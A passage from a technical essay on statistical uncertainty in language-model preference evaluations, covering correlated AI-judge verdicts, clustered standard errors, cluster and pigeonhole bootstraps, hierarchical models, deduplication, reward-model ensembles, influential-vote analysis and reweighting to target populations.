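An analyst who pooled the rows and ignored the prompts would report 1.58 points for each of the first three datasets. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way.

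If a new prompt costs no more than another label on an old one, new prompts are always the better purchase for estimating an average. When prompts are expensive, some repetition pays. Suppose preparing a prompt and its responses costs $c_p$ and each label costs $c_l$. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_l} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

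In Miller's example, the second ratio is 2. If preparing a prompt costs eight times as much as collecting a label, it is best to collect four labels per prompt.

### Repeated verdicts from one AI judge

These calculations assume that the labels on a prompt come from independently chosen judges. Repeated labels from one AI judge are much closer to copies. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models 225 scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and ran every scenario 30 or 50 times at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The median correlation between runs was 0.985. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, but the median effective sample size was 227. Treating 30 runs per scenario as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

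A judge's repeated ratings of the same answer stay correlated even when the judge is allowed more randomness. At a temperature of 0.7, Zhang and Martinez found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on the part of their benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Ten ratings of an answer were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For one of the most consistent judges, they calculated that doubling the ratings from ten to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

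Correlated ratings can also bias an estimate, even when every answer has the same number of ratings. Without human labels, a statistical model can estimate a judge's error rates from how often its ratings of the same answer agree. If the ratings were independent, near-unanimous agreement would mean errors were rare. But a judge that repeats the same mistake ten times also produces ratings that agree, so a model that assumes independence underestimates its error rate.

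Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings that combined different judges, prompts and test sets, and compared the results with human labels. It underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42, with a median shortfall of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from the human labels. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, increasing the number of ratings per answer from three to twenty only reduced the shortfall from 0.225 to 0.216.

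## Standard errors, resampling and models that respect the groups

If an analyst knows which comparisons share a prompt or a judge, they can treat each group, rather than each row, as one draw from the super-population. Clustered standard errors, the cluster bootstrap and hierarchical models do this in different ways. Deduplication instead deletes redundant rows before the analysis.

### Clustered standard errors

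The ordinary formula leaves out the terms for comparisons that vary together. A clustered standard error estimates them from the data. In the version that Miller recommends, its square is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j \text{ in } c} e_i\, e_j$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error and $e_i$ is the score of comparison $i$ minus the average score. The inner sum includes each pair of comparisons in cluster $c$ once. If the scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Pairs from different clusters do not appear, because the formula assumes that clusters are independent.

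There is a quicker way to calculate it. Let $R_c$ be the sum of the deviations $e_i$ in cluster $c$. Apart from a negligible correction, the clustered standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c R_c^2}$$

Suppose A's 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons came from 200 prompts with five comparisons each. At a win rate of 60%, the expected number of wins per prompt is three, so $R_c$ is the number of wins minus three:

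| A's wins out of five | Prompts | $R_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 |
| 0 | 40 | −3 |

The squares of $R_c$ over all 200 prompts add up to 700, so the standard error is $\sqrt{700}/1000$, or 2.65 percentage points, compared with 1.55 from the ordinary formula. The 95% interval widens from 57.0–63.0% to 54.8–65.2%, and the analyst does not have to estimate an intra-cluster correlation or assume that it is the same for every prompt. The clustered formula also handles exact copies. If a script loads a file of 200 comparisons five times and the analyst treats each set of copies as a cluster, the formula gives the correct standard error of 3.46 points.

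The sandwich estimator for Bradley-Terry scores needs the same change. The analyst sums the gradients within each cluster before squaring them. In the example, this raises the standard error of A's 0.405 lead from 0.065 to 0.110.

To compare two reward models on the same test comparisons, an analyst can apply Miller's paired version to the difference between the models on each comparison. The difference is 1 if only the first model predicts the verdict correctly, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Clustering these differences by prompt accounts for both the test set the models share and the prompts that comparisons share.

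Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is a rough intra-cluster correlation, calculated from the design effect (the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors) assuming all clusters are the same size.

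| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

In DROP, for example, the squared ratio is 9.3 and the average passage has 16.4 questions, so the correlation is 8.3/15.4, or 0.54. If some passages have many more questions than others, the true correlation is lower. DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H loses much less precision because each passage has only three or four questions and the answers within a passage are less alike. These figures measure correctness rather than preferences, so they don't show how strongly verdicts on one prompt are correlated.

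*Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), sets out the method's assumptions. Comparisons in the same cluster can depend on each other in any way, but the analyst must know which cluster each comparison belongs to, and different clusters must be independent. If the analyst puts two near-identical prompts in separate clusters, the standard error will still be too small.

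### Redrawing whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap makes the same correction by resampling. In the example, the analyst draws 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200 and keeps all five comparisons for each prompt drawn. If a prompt comes up twice, all its comparisons count twice. The remaining steps are the same as in the ordinary bootstrap. The *evalci* library provides the cluster bootstrap for repeated answers to the same question and for questions about a shared passage.

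To account for clusters, the Bayesian bootstrap needs only one weight per cluster. The analyst draws a weight for each prompt from an exponential distribution, applies it to every comparison on that prompt, and divides by the total weight. Copies of a comparison then share the same weight, so their combined weight no longer varies too little between draws. In the example, resampling prompts gives a standard error of 2.65 points and weighting them gives 2.64, both in line with the formula.

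When clusters differ in size, the number of comparisons varies between resamples, so the analyst should divide the wins in each resample by the number of comparisons in that resample, not by the original 1,000.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, compared the ordinary and cluster bootstraps on real preference data. They gave four language models 200 sets of research papers and asked each model to propose an experiment for every set. The four proposals for each set formed six pairs, or 1,200 in all, and another language model judged every pair in both orders. The researchers merged the two verdicts on each pair into one, because counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample size. They left out the 250 pairs whose verdicts did not agree on a winner and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the other 950.

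They then calculated 95% intervals by resampling either single pairs or whole sets of papers, with 10,000 resamples each:

| Model | Width, resampling pairs | Width, resampling sets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.268 | 0.299 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.248 | 0.302 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 0.245 | 0.311 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.277 | 0.333 | 20% |

A 27% wider interval means a 61% larger variance, so ignoring the shared papers had considerably overstated the amount of evidence. The ranking was still the same in every resample under both methods, which is unsurprising because neighbouring models were at least 0.52 apart, more than the full width of any interval. If the models were closer together, the choice of what to resample could determine whether a lead looks reliable.

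Resampling the papers does not account for the judge's errors, which affect all 200 sets. In a deliberately extreme test, Wang and colleagues awarded all 250 excluded pairs to the lower-ranked model, and the top two models swapped places, as did the bottom two. A second judge from a different model family produced the original ranking.

### Modelling the clusters

Resampling clusters produces no variation when every cluster has the same result. If A wins all 20 comparisons, five on each of four prompts, every resample contains only wins and the clustered standard error is zero. A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids this zero estimate of uncertainty by giving each prompt its own win rate and treating those rates as draws from a common distribution.

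Bowyer and colleagues describe a simple version for questions grouped into clusters. If $\theta$ is the overall win rate and $\theta_t$ the rate in cluster $t$, the model is

$$\theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad Y_t \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N_t, \theta_t)$$

where $Y_t$ is the number of wins in $N_t$ comparisons. The parameter $d$ controls how similar the clusters are. The intra-cluster correlation is $1/(1+d)$, so a large $d$ means nearly independent comparisons and a $d$ near zero means that comparisons in a cluster nearly always agree. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for $\theta$ and an exponential prior with mean 1 for $d$. To find the posterior, they draw many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the priors, weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts, and resample the pairs in proportion to those weights.

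For the 20 straight wins, a uniform prior gave an interval from 84% to 99.9% when the comparisons were assumed to be independent. The hierarchical model widens it to about 58% to 99.7%, because it allows that the 20 wins from four prompts may be worth little more than four independent ones. Four wins in a row are quite likely even if the true win rate is well below 84%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this hierarchical model on simulated clustered data. They compared it with ordinary and clustered versions of the normal approximation and the bootstrap, and with methods that assume independence, including the Wilson interval. Only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size. In small datasets, even intervals based on clustered standard errors had the wrong coverage.

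As in the test with independent questions, the data came from the same model and priors as the analysis, which guaranteed that the hierarchical model would have correct coverage on average. Results within the simulated clusters were also unusually similar. Under the exponential prior, half of the datasets have an intra-cluster correlation above 0.59, higher than the rough estimate for DROP. The experiment is good evidence against using clustered standard errors in small, strongly clustered datasets. It is weaker evidence about how the hierarchical model performs when accuracy on real prompts does not follow a beta distribution. With other distributions of true accuracy, the hierarchical model's coverage was generally no worse than the normal approximation's.

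A hierarchical Bradley-Terry model can add a random prompt effect to A's lead over B. Its scores then describe A's lead on a typical prompt. Suppose the prompt effects are normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 and A wins 60% of comparisons overall. A's lead on a typical prompt is 0.54 in log-odds, compared with 0.405 in a model without prompt effects, because averaging over very different prompts pulls the overall win rate towards 50%. The two kinds of score are different quantities, but converting both to average win rates makes them comparable on one leaderboard.

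### Choosing the cluster

The choice of cluster depends on what would change in a second dataset. If a developer would collect new prompts but use the same judges, the interval should account for the choice of prompts. If the developer would also hire new judges, the interval should account for the choice of judges too. When one kind of group sits entirely inside another, clustering by the larger group accounts for both. For instance, Anthropic's crowdworkers each had many conversations, so clustering by worker also allows for dependence within a conversation.

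*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a leaderboard design for AI agents that operate a computer, clusters standard errors by judge. Users submit tasks, two agents attempt each task, and people vote on the results without knowing which agent produced them. One judge may cast many votes, and that judge's leanings affect all of them. Each task enters the data only once, and if several people judge the same pair of results, their consensus counts as one outcome. Clustering by task would therefore put every outcome in its own cluster and reproduce the ordinary standard error.

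This reasoning depends on tasks being distinct, so CoArena checks new tasks for near-copies of the same user's recent ones. Similar tasks from different users could still create dependence that clustering by judge would not account for. The paper does not test whether clustering by judge gives the right coverage, because it contains no measurements from real votes and its simulation draws votes independently.

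Repeated runs of a few prompts call for clustering by prompt. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) studied which brands AI assistants recommend. One part of the study ran 50 prompts a total of 750 times for each model setting. Resampling the 50 prompts gave appreciably wider intervals than a Wilson formula that treated each combination of run and brand as independent.

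An analyst with only one AI judge cannot cluster by judge. All the comparisons would be in one cluster, their deviations from the average would add up to zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero. The analyst can cluster by prompt instead, but the interval then describes what this judge would prefer on new prompts. It does not show how the result would change with another judge.

Data sources pose a similar problem. A dataset merged from eight public collections has only eight clusters when clustered by source, and those collections are not a random sample. Reporting each source's result separately, with prompts as clusters, is often more informative than reporting one interval that treats the eight sources as a random sample.

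### Too few clusters, or one that is too large

The theory behind clustered standard errors requires many clusters, however many comparisons each one contains. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, Cameron and Miller (2015) recommend the method when the number of clusters is large. In their later lecture slides, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), they warn that many applications have too few clusters, which makes intervals too narrow, and that this can happen even with many clusters.

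The best case is easy to calculate. If all clusters are the same size and their averages follow a normal distribution, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on either side has the following coverage:

| Clusters | Actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |

In this best case, two changes restore 95% coverage. With $G$ clusters, the analyst multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five judges. The ordinary cluster bootstrap has the same weakness as the uncorrected formula, because its resamples only recombine the same five judges.

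CoArena uses the factor $G/(G-1)$ and publishes no interval unless there are more judges than estimated scores. In Kovuru and Jannu's example of five agents and 211 votes, the leaderboard would show no intervals if three judges had cast all the votes. This rule avoids the worst cases, but six judges would satisfy it, and intervals based on so few could still be far too narrow.

A very large cluster can make the clustered standard error unreliable, even when there are hundreds of other clusters. Suppose one judge casts 500 votes and prefers A in 80% of them, while 500 other judges cast one vote each and split evenly. A's overall win rate is 65%, with a clustered standard error of 7.6 points. The prolific judge accounts for 98% of the estimated variance, so a different prolific judge could have produced a much smaller or larger standard error.

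*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) derives the exact condition under which the usual methods work with large clusters. By its count, 77% of the empirical articles published in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 did not meet that condition. It proposes a subsampling method that keeps the original estimate, or a weighted estimate that adjusts for cluster size.

Weighting can change the estimate considerably. In the hierarchical model, a cluster of $m$ comparisons has a weight roughly proportional to $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With an intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, the judge with 500 votes counts about as much as ten judges with one vote each, and the estimate falls from 65% to about 51%. The higher figure estimates the average vote in this dataset, while the lower one estimates the average judge's preference, so a leaderboard meant to represent users in general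 should probably report the lower one.

### Grouping by prompt and judge at once

Often each prompt goes to several judges and each judge sees many prompts, so neither group is nested within the other. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Clustering by prompt alone misses the dependence between one judge's verdicts on different prompts, and clustering by judge alone misses the dependence between different judges' verdicts on the same prompt.

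Two-way clustering includes both. The analyst calculates the variance with prompts as clusters, adds the variance with judges as clusters, and subtracts the part that the two calculations share:

$$V = V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{judge}} - V_{\text{both}}$$

If each judge sees a prompt only once, $V_{\text{both}}$ is the ordinary variance. Suppose 100 judges each compare A and B on 10 of 200 prompts, which gives every prompt five verdicts. Let the correlation be 0.2 between verdicts on the same prompt and 0.05 between verdicts by the same judge. With A winning 60% of the 1,000 comparisons, the standard errors are:

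| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.55 |
| Clustered by judge | 1.87 |
| Clustered by prompt | 2.08 |
| Clustered by both | 2.32 |

With the same number of comparisons and the same two correlations, the correct standard error would be 5.3 points if five judges had each covered all 200 prompts. Each judge's habits would affect 200 verdicts instead of ten. An estimate of that standard error from five judges would also be unreliable. In small datasets, the subtraction in the formula can produce a negative variance estimate.

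Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a resampling method for crossed data. The analyst draws prompts and judges separately, each with replacement. If a prompt comes up three times and a judge twice, that judge's verdict on that prompt counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates the rule with an example in which five rows for the same person and item become 30 in the resample. The method works even if most judges saw only a few prompts, and it does not require fitting a model of prompt and judge effects.

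*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) cites McCullagh's 2000 proof that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data. The pigeonhole bootstrap is conservative, and Owen found that it overstates the variance by about twice the ordinary bootstrap's variance. This happens because randomness that belongs to neither the prompt nor the judge enters through both draws and is counted three times instead of once.

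The pigeonhole bootstrap overstates uncertainty less when the dependence is stronger. In the example with 100 judges, it would give a standard error of about 3.2 points instead of 2.32, which is more than a third too large. If dependence had made the true variance ten times the ordinary one, the interval would be only about 10% too wide. A Bayesian version draws a random weight for each prompt and each judge, then weights each judgment by the product of the two. The same approach extends to three or more kinds of group, but with three, it counts the leftover randomness seven times.

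### Removing copies

Clustering keeps every row, so it doesn't correct the bias that uneven copying introduces into an estimate. If a script copied ten of A's losses ten times each, a cluster bootstrap will produce a wide interval around the wrong win rate. The analyst has to delete accidental copies before calculating anything.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, removed duplicates from a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They deleted any pair whose conversation history, chosen response and rejected response all matched those of another pair. They searched across all the sources together, which also catches copies introduced by merging overlapping collections.

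Exact matching can distort preference rates when the data include repeated labels from different judges. Suppose five judges compare the same two responses and four prefer the first. The four agreeing records match on all three fields, so deduplication keeps only one. It also keeps the dissenting record, which has the chosen and rejected responses swapped, so an 80% preference becomes an even split. Including the judge's identity in the match would prevent this.

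Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) presents two methods for finding these in language model training text. One finds any passage of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that occurs in more than one document. The other looks for documents that are similar as a whole. It splits each document into overlapping five-token sequences and calculates the Jaccard index, the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that occur in either.

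Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates the index from a short signature of each document. With their settings, a pair with Jaccard index $s$ becomes a candidate with probability

$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

This is 99.5% for an index of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6. They counted a candidate pair as near-copies if its edit similarity was also above 0.8, meaning that one document can be changed into the other by editing less than a fifth as many tokens as the longer one contains. They found that near-copies made up 3% of one large web dataset and nearly 14% of another, although the creators of both had already removed some duplicates.

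These thresholds suit web pages better than prompts. "Explain photosynthesis" is too short to contain a five-word sequence, and adding "briefly" makes a third of the prompt different. Lee and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a dataset of single sentences, where 90% of the examples were shorter than 50 tokens. Long responses have the opposite problem, because two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ only in the final number, and that number may decide which one is better. Treating them as copies could delete the comparisons that train a reward model to check the answer.

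Looser matching also produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues searched their data for overlap with benchmark prompts, flagging any example that shared a run of 13 words. On inspection, about 23% of the flagged examples were not real overlap. They then searched for runs as short as five words, using a language model to reject common phrases, and found no further real overlap.

Removing exact or approximate matches does not remove the dependence between comparisons that share a prompt. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, for example, and none is a copy of another. Matching on text also cannot detect dependence through shared judges, because the text of a record does not show which judge supplied the verdict. Keeping only one comparison per prompt would waste data. With 200 prompts, five comparisons each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the full dataset carries as much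 information as 333 independent comparisons, while the reduced one has only 200.

To find near-copies, Lee and colleagues linked every matching pair of documents and treated each connected group as a set of near-copies. An analyst can use the same groups as clusters when computing standard errors, which keeps reworded versions of a prompt in the data without assuming they are independent.

### When repeated prompts belong in the data

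Lee and colleagues report "no observed disadvantages" of deduplication for training language models. Deduplication may have a disadvantage for evaluation, because how often a prompt occurs may be part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If a fifth of users ask for a joke, an average over users should give jokes a fifth of the weight.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 votes concern the same request for a joke and the other 800 each concern a different prompt. A wins 80% of the joke votes and 55% of the rest, or 60% overall. Keeping only one joke vote would reduce A's win rate to about 55%. That figure gives each distinct prompt equal weight, however often users send it, so deleting the repeated votes would introduce an error if the purpose is to predict which system users prefer.

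The estimate is 60% however the repetition arose, but the interval depends on the cause. If 200 unrelated visitors typed the request and the systems wrote fresh jokes each time, the votes are independent draws, and the ordinary standard error of 1.55 points is right. If one visitor submitted it all 200 times, or if every visitor saw the same two stored jokes, the votes form a cluster, and treating them as one raises the standard error to 4.2 points.

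An evaluator who doesn't know where the repetition came from can keep the votes and cluster them by prompt as a precaution. The interval may then be too wide, and one prompt will dominate the estimated variance. Recording an anonymous visitor identifier and whether each response was new would resolve this uncertainty better than any statistical correction.

### Reward models trained on grouped data

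The same repairs apply to reward models, where the scores come from a trained network rather than an average. A developer who treats prompts as the clusters could proceed as follows:

1. Delete accidental copies, and give reworded versions of a prompt the same group label.
2. Assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets, so that no prompt appears in more than one.
3. For each ensemble member, draw one random weight per group and multiply the loss on all its comparisons by that weight.
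4. Calculate the lead of one response over another within each member, and use the standard deviation of the leads as the error bar.
5. Cluster by group when calculating a standard error for accuracy on the test set.

Drawing one weight per group takes no more computation than drawing one per comparison. It also fits the loss OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which already averages the pairs from each prompt. If the developer redraws groups with replacement instead of weighting them, each member leaves out about 37% of the groups. The developer can then test that member on those groups without leakage from other comparisons on the same prompt.

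For a linear head on fixed embeddings, the developer can add up the gradients for each prompt and apply the clustered sandwich formula once, instead of training an ensemble. In the earlier example with five copies of each of ten legal comparisons, the ordinary posterior gave the legal weight a standard deviation of 0.32. Clustering the copies gives a standard error of about 0.65. This estimate is still rough because there are only ten clusters, but it no longer makes the dataset appear to cover legal accuracy well.

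If a reward model has to work for new judges as well as new prompts, the developer must keep the test judges and test prompts out of training. Holding out 20% of prompts and 20% of judges leaves 64% of a fully crossed dataset for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% pairs training prompts with test judges or test prompts with training judges, so the developer can't use it for either. This is a large loss for a small dataset, and testing new prompts and new judges separately may be more practical.

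The main experiments on reward-model ensembles do not show how much prompt-level resampling would help, because the researchers either weighted single comparisons, as Gleave and Irving did, or did not resample at all. Researchers could test this directly by extending Gleave and Irving's experiment with artificial verdicts. They could add a random error shared by all the verdicts on a post, train one ensemble with a weight per comparison and another with a weight per post, and count how often each ensemble's intervals contain the known preference.

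## Influential examples and unrepresentative samples

Even a confidence interval that accounts for every shared prompt and judge does not show whether a few unusual examples determine the result or whether the judges resemble the people whose preferences matter.

### Finding the most influential votes

To check whether a ranking depends on a few votes, an analyst could delete every possible small set of votes and refit the scores each time. With 57,477 votes, there are already about 1.65 billion possible pairs. Huang and colleagues avoid this search with an approximation that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) introduced in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They proceed as follows:

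1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes and choose two systems, one inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the closest pair.
2. Estimate how much the removal of each vote would change the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher system ahead, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

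For votes without ties, removing vote $n$ changes the scores by approximately

$$-H^{-1} x_n (y_n - p_n), \qquad H = \sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\, x_m x_m^\top$$

where $x_n$ has a 1 for the first system, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, $y_n$ is 1 if the first system won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is its predicted chance of winning. Surprising verdicts have the most influence. If a system had a 95% chance of winning, a loss contributes −0.95 to the formula and a win only 0.05.

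A won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with B, so $H$ is 240, and removing one win lowers A's lead of 0.405 by about 0.4/240, or 0.0017. At that rate, erasing the lead would take 243 removals, but with an exact refit, removing 201 wins is enough to put B ahead. The approximation is more accurate for smaller changes.

Every change of order that Huang and colleagues report is real because the refit confirms it. But the method can miss other changes, since several votes may have a large effect together even if none looks influential alone, so a ranking that passes the check may still be fragile.

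The same calculation works for a linear reward head, with the difference between two embeddings in place of $x_n$. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, ten concerned legal accuracy, and judges preferred the more accurate response in eight of them. Removing seven of those eight would make the reward model score the less accurate response higher. Making it score the less clear response higher would take 419 removals.

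### How few votes change the leader

The table shows how many votes Huang and colleagues removed to change the top-scoring system in several public datasets. The last column applies to Arena's interval-based ranking, where systems with overlapping intervals can share first place. The top group counts as changed when any system joins or leaves it.

| Dataset and judges | Votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change the top group |
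|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena, people | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Search Arena, people | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| Webdev Arena, people | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| MT-bench, people | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |
| MT-bench, AI | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | 40 (1.67%) |

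Removing votes at random has a much smaller effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of each dataset 100 times, and the top system changed only on Chatbot Arena with human judges, in 23 of the 100 trials. A random selection includes votes for and against the leader, so their effects largely cancel, whereas the worst-case selection contains only votes that help the leader. The bootstrap also changes the data at random, so a result can be stable across resamples and still depend on a small, specific set of votes.

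### Near-ties and larger leads

One correct objection to the two-vote result on Chatbot Arena is that two nearly equal systems are bound to change places when a few votes disappear. Removing 1% of votes at random shifts a score by only about a tenth of its standard error. If this changed the leader in 23% of trials, the lead was only about 0.07 standard errors. An ordinary bootstrap would have put the leading system first in about 53% of resamples, so the interval for the difference would already have shown a tie.

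If removing two votes can reverse a lead, that lead is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The squared sandwich standard error is the sum of the squared influences of all the votes, so removing $k$ votes can change a lead by at most about $\sqrt{k}$ standard errors. For two votes the limit is about 1.41 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

When a reversal takes more votes, the number alone does not show whether the lead was significant. For two closely matched systems with $n$ votes between them, it takes about $z\sqrt{n}$ removals to erase a lead of $z$ standard errors. A lead of 1.96 standard errors disappears after 62 removals from 1,000 votes (6.2%), or 470 removals from 57,477 (0.8%). With more than about 38,000 votes, removing 1% of them is always enough to erase a lead that is only just significant, so the ranking fails a 1% test. In a small dataset,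 a ranking can pass that test even though a few removals would change it. Huang and colleagues also tested 278 tennis matches and found that removing six changed the top player. Those six were 2.2% of the data, so the ranking passed the 1% test.

Percentages also make it harder to compare MT-bench with Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench is also smaller. By the same formula, erasing an equally significant lead takes about four times as large a share of MT-bench's 3,355 votes as of Chatbot Arena's 57,477. MT-bench also has only six systems, so a larger share of its votes involves the top two.

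Interval-based rankings only partly answer the objection. They treat near-ties as ties, but whether two intervals overlap also depends on a threshold. If a system's upper bound is just below the leader's lower bound, a small shift brings it into the top group. On Chatbot Arena with human judges, Vision Arena and Search Arena, the change was of this kind, with a new system joining the group. This also explains how Search Arena's top group could change after 25 removals when changing which system had the top score took 61. The Webdev result is more informative because a system that had been alone in first place lost that position, though only after 160 removals.

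Worst-case removal is most useful when errors in the data may not be random. Broderick and colleagues recommend it to readers who worry about such errors in how a sample was assembled. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that Chatbot Arena did not require voters to register. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million changed the top rankings. Standard errors don't account for such manipulation, but the number of removals needed to change a ranking roughly indicates how few manipulated votes could change it.

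The method also identifies specific votes to inspect. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) suggests that influential sets can reveal duplicated records or dependence on a subgroup. In the two Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed version of GPT-4 had lost to much weaker systems on programming questions. (The paper is inconsistent about which of two versions was second.) When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it favoured the GPT-4 answer both times. That is a reason to inspect the votes but not to delete them, because strong systems sometimes lose, and deleting only one system's surprising losses would bias the ranking in its favour.

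### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Keeping or removing a few votes does not help if the whole sample over-represents one kind of user. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 votes on systems A and B from visitors to a programming website, but plans to release the product to the general public:

| Group | Votes | Share of votes | Share of target users | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 900 | 90% | 30% | 70% |
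| Other users | 100 | 10% | 70% | 40% |

A wins 67% of the votes, with a 95% interval from 64.1% to 69.9%. Among the target users, 30% belong to a group that prefers A 70% of the time and 70% belong to a group that prefers it 40% of the time, so A's win rate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%, or 49%. With 100,000 votes in the same proportions as the original sample, the interval would narrow to 66.7–67.3%, but its center would still be 18 points above the target users' win rate.

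With two groups, this selection bias equals the error in one group's share times the difference between the groups' win rates. Here it is 0.6 × 30, or 18 points. Over-representing a group causes no bias if its members have the same preferences as everyone else. A developer therefore needs to know both who voted and which characteristics predict preferences.

Public leaderboards rely on people who choose to take part. Chiang and colleagues report that 77% of Chatbot Arena conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and less than 2% were in each other language. The leaderboard's error bars do not show how the ranking would change with a different mix of languages.

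### Reweighting to the target population

If the developer knows the target shares, they can weight each vote by its group's target share divided by that group's share of the sample. In the example, a programmer's vote has a weight of 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, and any other vote has a weight of 0.7/0.1, or 7. The weighted win rate is 49%, the correct value for the target shares. For Bradley-Terry scores or a reward model, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the same weight.

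The cost is a loss of precision. Kish's formula for unequal weights gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(900 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 100 \times 7)^2}{900 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 100 \times 49} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{5{,}000} = 200$$

so 1,000 votes are worth about 200. Calculating the variance separately within each group gives a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from 42% to 56%. The 100 other users account for 98% of the variance, and even an unlimited supply of programmers would only reduce the standard error to 3.4 points. If the developer had collected 300 votes from programmers and 700 from other users in the first place, it would have been 1.5 points.

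This interval treats the target shares as known. If programmers make up 40% of target users instead of 30%, the correct win rate is 52%. Reweighting also assumes that the people sampled from a group resemble the rest of that group. Non-programmers who visit a programming website may well differ from other non-programmers, and weighting by occupation will not correct for that.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, reweighted an evaluation to match census data. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, who compared 28 language models in conversations on topics of their choice. A hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with ties gave each language model a general score and adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its census share. Hierarchical models pull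 the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, which makes them less noisy but may hide real differences.

Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth for the same age groups. Some of these shifts could be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, but they still suggest that a leaderboard with mostly young voters could rank models incorrectly for older users.

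### What a single reward averages over

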